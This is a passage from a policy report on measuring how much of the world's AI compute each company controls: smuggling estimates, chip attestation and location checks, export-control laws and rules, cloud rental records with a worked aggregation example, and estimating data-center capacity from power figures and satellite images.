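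One Epoch AI estimate starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or overstated claims and for chips that never reached China, then divides it by the fraction of smuggling it thinks is detected. It takes 25% as the most likely detection rate, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80% in its main text (60% in a footnote).

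The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who don't use these sellers, it estimates a total of 700,000 H100e for both years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the estimate based on allegations, but the combined figure is closer to the gray-market estimate. Epoch says this is because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median. The figure of 660,000 therefore looks more exact than it is, and the interval is more useful.

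Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, the larger involving Super Micro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China. A registry could help settle such disputes because it would list the serial number of each chip in question, and inspectors could ask to see those chips.

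Other estimates are in the same range but aren't independent. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach 452,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Some of the underlying evidence is thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces, found 132 listings for restricted chips, and inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s from data it called patchy and likely unreliable.

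Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to compute in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but a gap this wide is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates.

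Gaps of this size would have little effect on a company's measured share. The interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e is about 1.5% to 8% of the world total, so if a registry missed every smuggled chip, a company with 15% would appear to have between 15.2% and 16.3%. But China's share ranges from 7% to 14% across the same interval.

### Evidence from the chips themselves

A chip registry depends on accurate and complete reports. Hardware tracking could supply some of them automatically, and each kind of tracking proves something different.

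| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | A genuine chip with a particular key is switched on | Where it is, who owns it and who uses it |
| Location check by signal delay | The chip is within some distance of a known server | Which building it is in, and whose it is |
| Running status | The chip is installed, and how busy it is | What it is computing, and for whom |

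Signed identity, or attestation, relies on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip. A server sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip signs its reply with the key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. A different chip with a copied label would fail the check because it lacks the key. In Nvidia's version, the chip also signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

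Nvidia's monitoring service offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It doesn't cover Nvidia's older Hoppers, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which together made up about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A regulator would have to check these chips in other ways. For Hoppers, it may be able to use a location check, since engineers have built a rudimentary one for the H100.

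Location checks time how long a chip takes to return the signed reply to a server. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each kilometer between server and chip adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip must be within 500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because network traffic also causes delays.

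Those ordinary delays limit the precision. The verifier has to accept the slowest honest replies, and that leaves room for a chip somewhere else to send its replies through an approved site. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate the distance that such a relay could hide as:

hidden distance = speed of light in fiber × (longest accepted time − shortest honest time) ÷ 2

In simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile network, the difference between those two times was 39 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 3,900 kilometers. A low-latency 5G service reduced it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers. The design puts a radio inside the chip package so the owner's servers and software can't interfere with the measurement. The design is promising, but nobody has built it. The simulations had one device on an otherwise empty network and left out the planned check against the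 mobile carrier's records.

There is much less public evidence from real hardware. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Nvidia was piloting software that infers a chip's country or region from delays between Nvidia's servers and a customer's GPUs. That is about as precise as an export rule needs, but it isn't precise enough for a cap on companies, because rival companies often have data centers a few kilometers apart and a delay check couldn't show whose building a chip was in. The check could still contradict a false registry entry, for example if Northwind registered chips in Ohio and the delays indicated they were in Japan.

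Status reports from chips would help in counting how many are operational. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis which found that H100s already contain counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. A chip's first report would give a date for its deployment, replacing guesses about the deployment lag. But a chip that sends no reports could be broken, switched off or in another country, or its owner could have uninstalled the reporting software. A cap should therefore count such a chip toward its registered owner's total until the owner shows what happened to it.

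### Objections to tracking

A list of where the world's AI chips are would interest thieves and hostile states. *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that information about hardware sites could make them targets for attack, sabotage or espionage. This is a fair objection to a public registry, but a confidential one could publish only each company's total. The largest campuses are already visible from the air, so a registry would add risk mainly by listing smaller sites and showing exactly what each site contains.

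Owners also worry about what else a tracking system could do. Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether location checks could act as a backdoor. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, and that its software only reads data. It has published the code that customers install so they can inspect it. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, security specialists say that location checks needn't compromise a chip's security or its owner's secrets.

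The features that reassure customers also make the software weaker as evidence. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator runs the reporting software and so can disable or remove it. *The Closing Window* instead calls for always-on tracking in new chips, which would stop working unless they could prove where they are.

A lock of that kind will sometimes stop honest owners. If the verifier accepts 99.9% of honest replies, one honest check in a thousand fails. Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore give each chip a short lease that renews with the next successful check, and would flag a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. They calculate a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for each run of 1,000 checks, provided that failures are independent. A fleet of a million chips would then produce about one false alarm per run. A network fault could make many chips fail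 together, which would invalidate the calculation. A share cap requires only a count, not a lock, and a regulator can fine a company for a missing report without switching anything off.

Privacy is less of a problem for data-center chips than for home computers. Under its attestation terms, Nvidia may collect certificates that identify each GPU, and sometimes an IP address, and it promises to delete the data once it is no longer needed. Logs of how a lab uses its chips would be far more sensitive, since they could reveal when a training run started and how large it was, but a cap on owned compute does not require such logs.

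Cost is a weak objection to delay-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of servers. Even the high figure is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's annual data-center revenue. The 5G design would cost more because it needs new chip packages and a private mobile cell at each site.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

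US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the diversion of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

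By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to keep it in the final version, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

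The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Under the draft that Newsroom America describes, a company could comply through inspections of its facilities, its own attestations or location signals from the chips. The evidence could be as strong as an unforgeable signed reply from a chip or as weak as a letter from its owner. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* relays this from Reuters).

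Nvidia has begun requiring some customers to use its monitoring software to track their chips. It announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. In November 2026, it reportedly began requiring the software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On November 30, it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, which will have to provide chip locations for US government audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for noncompliance. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say exactly how it will verify locations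 during the audits.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at that point, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is less than 2% of the Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, and it has sold many more since. The new requirement will raise the number covered, but it doesn't apply to the hyperscalers or to any data center in the United States. The act wouldn't cover chips that stay in the US either. A regulator could learn a good deal from both measures about chips in Malaysia, but almost nothing new about the fleets that a share cap would be most likely to limit.

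## What cloud providers know about their customers

A chip registry lists owners, not renters, so a regulator would need cloud providers' rental records to find the compute share of a lab such as OpenAI. Anthropic's providers now include Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, so no single provider can see Anthropic's total compute.

A regulator could also ask the lab how much compute it uses, but a lab near a cap has a reason to underreport, and the providers' records could reveal what it left out. Outsiders who estimate a lab's compute from its spending also have to guess at prices and chip types, and the records would replace those guesses.

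### What the records show

The most useful record is the contract. For a large rental, it usually specifies the customer's legal entity, the type and number of chips, the data center and the dates. Some contracts only commit the customer to spending a certain amount, and for those the provider would have to report the chips it had set aside.

A regulator could use invoices to check the number of chips a provider reports. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey in which long-term rental of a GB200 cost $3.30 an hour. At that price, a provider that reserved 100,000 GB200s for a lab would bill about $238 million for a 30-day month. If it billed twice that, the regulator could ask whether the lab had more chips than the provider had reported.

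Providers know less about what the chips are doing. In a typical rental, the provider manages the hardware while the customer controls the operating system and applications, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). A provider can see that thousands of chips have been busy for a month without knowing whether they are training a model or serving one. Calculating an actor's share doesn't require this information unless the cap exempts some kinds of work. If the cap exempted recommender systems, the provider would probably have to take the customer's word for what the chips were running.

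Regulators would also need a separate line for chips that a cloud company uses to sell access to a lab's models. Because the labs have different arrangements with their partners, Amazon's bill to Anthropic would include these chips, but Microsoft's bill to OpenAI would not.

### Parent companies and resellers

The legal entity on a contract may be a subsidiary that the provider has never heard of. Banks have the same problem, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to find out who owns and controls a company that opens an account. Under a US rule in effect since 2018, a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. In November 2026, the Treasury proposed letting banks get this information from third parties if the customer certifies that it is accurate, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes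 Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

The bank rule identifies people, but enforcing a share cap requires knowing which corporate group a customer belongs to. The Affiliates Rule, a 2025 US export rule, comes closer to this. It extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which their combined stakes, direct or indirect, reach 50%. A firm owned 30% by one blacklisted company and 25% by another is therefore covered. Tewarie (2025), in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*, notes that exporters can't comply without tracing a foreign customer's ownership up to its ultimate owners. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, a share cap should add up stakes only when the owners belong to the same group, because when two unrelated companies own chips together, neither has the whole amount.

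BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 and scheduled it to take effect again on November 10, 2026 (Edelman, 2025, *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*).

Resellers are a bigger problem, because a provider may have no contract with the company that ends up using its chips. For example, Microsoft almost certainly accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's chips was similar, CoreWeave was renting about 350,000 H100e to Microsoft, or 2% of the world's running compute. CoreWeave's contracts would show that Microsoft was paying for those chips, but not necessarily whether Microsoft used them itself or rented them to a lab. Microsoft would know, so the regulator would need a report from Microsoft too.

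### Adding up one lab's rented compute

Suppose an invented lab, Halden, rents from three clouds. The world has 10 million H100e running, and a law caps each company's used compute at 10%. Cloud A rents chips to Halden directly. Cloud B rents to HL Research, which Halden wholly owns. Cloud C rents to a reseller, Brightwater, which rents some of the chips to Halden and some to other companies and keeps the rest for its own work. The regulator receives these reports:

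| Report from | Customer named | Chips reserved | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Halden | 200,000 GB200s | 500,000 |
| Cloud B | HL Research | 300,000 H200s | 300,000 |
| Cloud C | Brightwater | 160,000 GB200s | 400,000 |
| Brightwater | Halden | 100,000 GB200s | 250,000 |
| Brightwater | Other companies | 40,000 GB200s | 100,000 |

The regulator converts the chips to H100e, then matches customers across reports. Providers may abbreviate or misspell names, so each customer should have a single code that every provider uses. Financial firms already use such a code, the legal entity identifier.

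Next, the regulator adds HL Research's chips to Halden's, because the two belong to the same group. It then subtracts the chips that Brightwater rents out from the chips that Brightwater rents. For any group of companies, the calculation is:

used compute = chips owned + chips rented from outsiders − chips rented to outsiders

Brightwater owns no chips, so it has 400,000 − 250,000 − 100,000 = 50,000 H100e. Halden owns none either, and has 500,000 + 300,000 + 250,000 = 1,050,000 H100e, or 10.5% of the world total, which is over the cap.

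Skipping a step would change the result. If the regulator searched the three clouds' reports only for Halden's name, it would find 5%. Including the subsidiary would raise this to 8%, still under the cap. If the regulator also added all of Cloud C's contract with Brightwater and the chips that Brightwater rents to Halden, it would get 14.5%, because it would count 250,000 H100e twice and include 150,000 that Halden never had.

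If Brightwater refused to report, the regulator would know only that Halden's share was between 8% and 12%, depending on how many of Brightwater's chips Halden was using. That range includes the cap, so the regulator couldn't tell whether Halden had broken the law. One missing report from a reseller can therefore matter more than small errors in all the other reports.

The formula can also be used to check the reports as a whole. Every rental adds to one group's compute and subtracts the same amount from another's, so the totals for all groups should add up to the number of chips that exist. If they add up to more, a group has probably failed to subtract chips it rented out. The check works only if every report uses the same date, because otherwise a reservation that moved between clouds could be counted twice or not at all.

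### Reserved chips, average use and peak use

The figures for Halden are for reserved capacity, the chips that providers have set aside for it. Providers could instead report how much customers used. Suppose Halden uses 540 million H100e-hours in a 30-day month. Over the month's 720 hours, that averages 750,000 H100e. For three days, Halden also rents 100,000 H100e on demand, without a reservation, to finish a training run while all its reserved chips are busy.

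| What the regulator counts | Halden's compute | Share of 10M H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | 1,050,000 H100e | 10.5% |
| Average use | 750,000 H100e | 7.5% |
| Peak use | 1,150,000 H100e | 11.5% |

Halden falls under the cap when measured by average use because it left almost 30% of its reserved capacity idle. The 7.5% figure is also misleading, because it compares Halden's busy chips with all the world's running chips, busy or not. To correct this, the regulator would need usage logs from every owner in the world to see how busy the other chips were.

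Peak use includes the on-demand chips, but adding up each provider's separate measurement can overstate the total. If Halden rented the extra 100,000 H100e from Cloud A and then moved the work to Cloud B, both clouds would include that amount in Halden's peak. The sum would be 1,250,000 H100e, which Halden never had at one time. To avoid this, providers would have to report hourly usage, which would reveal a lot about how the lab works.

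Reserved capacity seems the best basis for a cap on used compute. It measures what a lab could use, and the lab can't reduce it by leaving chips idle before an inspection. The regulator could add average on-demand use, which for Halden would be only 10,000 H100e over the month. If it worried about short training runs that use on-demand chips, it could add peak on-demand use instead. It should count reservations only once the chips are available.

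### Proposals and laws

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC checks by companies that rent out compute. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above a compute threshold, which would change over time to keep covering the development of the most capable models without burdening other customers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build the staff and expertise to run the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other researchers, proposed a broader role for providers, including verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules.

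In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its own KYC rule for cloud providers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance. That would have helped with cases like Brightwater's, if the reseller was foreign.

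The proposal would have produced little data for a share count. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* lists the customer records that providers would have had to keep, including names, addresses, card numbers, internet addresses and the time of each login. The number of chips a customer rents isn't on the list. The proposal seems to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn by late 2026. The requirement to report large training runs rested partly on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

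Congress has separately been working to keep Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend export controls to remote access when the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. Senators from both parties had introduced their own version the month before. IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

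The bill was still pending in the Senate at the start of December 2026, and some lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives access to a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or other countries under a US arms embargo.

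The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is far below what a share cap would allow. A company with 10% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 2,000 times as much.

A chip supplier must now obtain information about a data center's KYC checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

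The rule also applies after the chips are sold. A data center that starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs a license, even if it had no such customers when it bought the chips. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days to continue. The requirement applies even if the Chinese company rents through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, but a company has to file with BIS to use the exemption.

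Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority to do this. The agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals. If a court disagreed, the bill could provide the authority.

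According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms. This is a small-scale version of a compute share, with one cloud company's fleet as the total. It has the familiar weakness that a company can lower the share without renting fewer GPUs to Chinese firms. For example, a company that rents them 60,000 of its 100,000 GPUs could get below 50% by acquiring another 25,000 for other customers.

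### What a share count would need

The November rule gives regulators experience with tracing customers through several companies, but it is meant to restrict foreign users that the government considers dangerous. A measure of an actor's share of compute would have to cover ordinary American customers as well.

| | November 2026 rule | Share count |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Companies tied to restricted countries | All large customers |
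| Data centers | Outside the United States | Everywhere |
| Question | Is the customer above the threshold? | How many chips does it have? |
| Adding up | One data center, or several linked ones | All providers |
| Who holds the records | Suppliers, who must be able to show them to BIS | A regulator, which receives them regularly |

An especially important difference between the rule and a share count is how they add up chips. The rule's threshold applies to a single data center or to sites linked by networks that share resources and balance work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. The threshold doesn't seem to apply to the total that one customer rents from unconnected providers. A customer that rented 750 H100s from each of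 100 such providers might be below the threshold at every one, but a share count has to include all 75,000.

Another part of the rule requires records closer to those a share count needs. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. For these exempt shipments, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. A rental report could use nearly the same form, adding the start and end of each reservation and whether the customer rents the chips out again.

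The regulator could require reports only on cloud customers with at least 0.01% of the world total, or about 1,600 H100e at the end of 2025. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, a customer of that size would pay about $22 million a year. At most 10,000 end users could have that much compute at the same time, and the real number would be far lower. A lab that wanted to hide 1% of the world's compute in smaller accounts would need more than 100 of them, in the names of apparently unrelated companies. Providers would have to watch for such groups of accounts, for example by checking whether the same company pays for several of them.

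### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Cloud companies and labs treat their rental contracts as trade secrets. CoreWeave discloses its biggest customers' shares of its revenue but not their names. Competitors could also learn from a lab's reservations when it expects to start a large training run. This is a serious concern, although some competitors already have part of the information. Google, for example, knows how many chips it rents to Anthropic. Providers wouldn't have to see one another's reports, so only the regulator could add them up. It could publish whether each lab was under the cap and keep the amounts secret, but a leak from the regulator would do much more damage than a leak from one provider.

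Privacy law is also an obstacle. CDT objected that the 2024 proposal would have forced providers to give the government customer information that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, prohibits them from disclosing without a subpoena or other legal process. It also objected to making Americans prove they weren't foreign and to storing login records for a long time. A share count could avoid most of the privacy problems by collecting only the names of large companies and the number of chips each one rents. Lawmakers would still be wise to authorize the reports explicitly, because the act can cover the names and account records of corporate customers.

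Cost seems a weaker objection, at least with a high reporting threshold. Providers already need to know how many chips each large customer has reserved so they can bill correctly and avoid promising the same chips to two customers. Tracing parent companies and resellers would take more work, but the November rule now requires suppliers and foreign data centers to do much of it.

### Foreign clouds and a hyperscaler's own lab

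A lab could try to avoid the reports by renting from foreign providers. It couldn't move most of its compute to them, because the five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute and few other providers could supply a million H100e. But a lab slightly over its cap might need to move only a small part, which a single large foreign provider might be able to supply.

The United States could make reporting a condition of buying American chips, as it has begun to do for data centers with Chinese customers. This would work well on providers that want to keep expanding, but less well on those that already have enough chips, since the main penalty would be losing access to new ones. The requirement would also probably need clearer legal authority than the November rule has.

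Reports from hyperscalers with their own labs would be the hardest to trust. When Google rents chips to Anthropic, the regulator can ask Anthropic to confirm the contract, but no outside party signs a contract when Google assigns chips to DeepMind.

The regulator could reverse the burden of proof by counting all of a hyperscaler's running chips as its own unless an outside customer confirms that it is renting them. On the estimates given earlier, that would assign Alphabet about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 1.6 million for DeepMind alone. Alphabet would have a reason to exaggerate how much it rented to others. A customer near its cap would refuse to confirm an exaggerated figure, but a small company far below its cap might confirm one in exchange for a discount. Inspectors would therefore need to check some smaller customers too, for instance by comparing the chips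 they claim to rent with what they pay.

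## Data-center reporting and observation from outside

Rental records come from companies that may have reasons to misreport. A regulator can get separate evidence from the data centers themselves, because a large AI data center draws as much electricity as a city and has to get rid of the heat. Outsiders can estimate a site's power from its permits or cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds.

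### From a building's power to its chips

The calculation has three steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ overhead ratio

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

The overhead ratio is the peak power draw of the whole facility divided by the peak draw of its computing equipment. It is above 1 because cooling, power supplies and lighting also use electricity. Epoch AI normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

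Epoch AI has six sources for the facility power of a building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The campus uses air cooling, which needs more electricity than evaporating water, so 1.4 seems a reasonable ratio of facility power to IT power. That leaves 105 MW for IT. At 2,090 watts per GB200, the building could run about 50,000 GB200s, or 127,000 H100e.

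Other assumptions give very different answers for the same 147 MW:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e at a ratio of 1.4 | H100e at a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,454 W | 72,000 | 84,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 127,000 | 148,000 |

The choice of overhead ratio changes the result by 17%, much less than the choice of chip can. The result also depends on the power figure. With GB200s and a ratio of 1.4, the lowest power figure from Epoch AI's sources gives 120,000 H100e and the highest gives 164,000.

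Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the whole campus at 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, enough for about 394,000 GB200s. Oracle was reported to be buying 400,000 for a site in Texas, presumably this one. The close match may not be independent confirmation, since Epoch AI could have used the same report.

When nobody has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from its data on chip owners, assuming that a chip starts running one quarter after its sale. For example, it estimates that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. Site estimates made this way can't serve as an independent check on the ownership data.

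A site's mix of chips also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Nebraska site with four generations of TPU has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e of compute. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028, power will rise by two-thirds to 395 MW and compute will increase about 4.5-fold to 904,000 H100e.

### Four meanings of a megawatt

Companies and officials often quote megawatts without saying what they measured. The Abilene building would have about 92 MW of server power, 105 MW of IT power (which adds network switches and similar equipment) and 147 MW of facility power. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, IT power totals 15.7 GW and facility power totals 20.4 GW.

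An electricity meter measures actual consumption, which typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity because chips sit idle and operators stop machines for maintenance. At 70%, the building would draw an average of 103 MW. An analyst who mistook that average for peak facility power would estimate only 89,000 H100e.

Applying an average overhead ratio to peak power also causes errors. Google reported an average ratio of 1.09 for its data centers in 2025, but the ratio of peak capacities is higher because cooling must be sized for the hottest days. Dividing a Google site's peak power by 1.09 instead of 1.2 would overstate its IT power by 10%.

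### Counting fans from orbit

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. High-resolution satellite images show all three, and Epoch AI uses the cooling units to estimate power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

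It estimates a cooling unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling capacity.

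That was one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could obtain the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known chip count, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

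For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a range of about 71 to 140 MW. The estimate of a company's total would be more accurate if the errors at its sites were independent. With ten equal sites, it would be within about 11% of the truth 80% of the time. But a wrong assumption about chip type or overhead could affect all ten sites, and adding more sites wouldn't reduce that error.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

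Permits help catch such errors. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, but some buy much less, especially at the largest sites. Applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Tax agreements and grid operators' lists of new customers sometimes provide details missing from the permits. All these documents describe plans, which can change, and some local governments don't put them online.

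A regulator would also need a method that other people could repeat, because a company accused of breaking a cap would demand to see how the estimate was made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its model, but it sells the results and doesn't make the model public.

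### SpaceX's filing and the satellite estimates

Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, is a useful case because SpaceX has published numbers that outsiders can compare with the images. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". That is about 1,900 watts per chip, which is close to the server power of a GB200. Epoch AI therefore reads "compute power" as server power and converts it to 239 MW of IT power. Treating the 210 MW as facility power and dividing by 1.4 would have led to an estimate of only 72,000 chips.

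Satellite images were most useful when they contradicted a public claim. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, from the minor outlet 3DTested, reports that Epoch AI's analysis of a satellite image found only 350 MW of cooling. That could have cooled at most about 170,000 GB200s, not the 550,000 chips advertised. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power that January and dates the second cluster, of 110,000 GB300s, to April.

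By mid-June, Epoch AI believed SpaceX had also installed the next phase in the prospectus, at least 220,000 more GB300s. If so, the prospectus figures imply 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's cooling model gives about 850 MW and its estimate of the site's power generation gives about 900 MW, both within roughly 10% of that figure. Epoch AI already knew SpaceX's figures, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a blind test would be.

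SpaceX's own totals are harder to reconcile. Its *S-1/A* gives the two Colossus sites a combined "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". A later quarterly report gives 1.4 GW, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimates come to about 1.13 GW when converted to server power. SpaceX may have added chips since June or counted more equipment.

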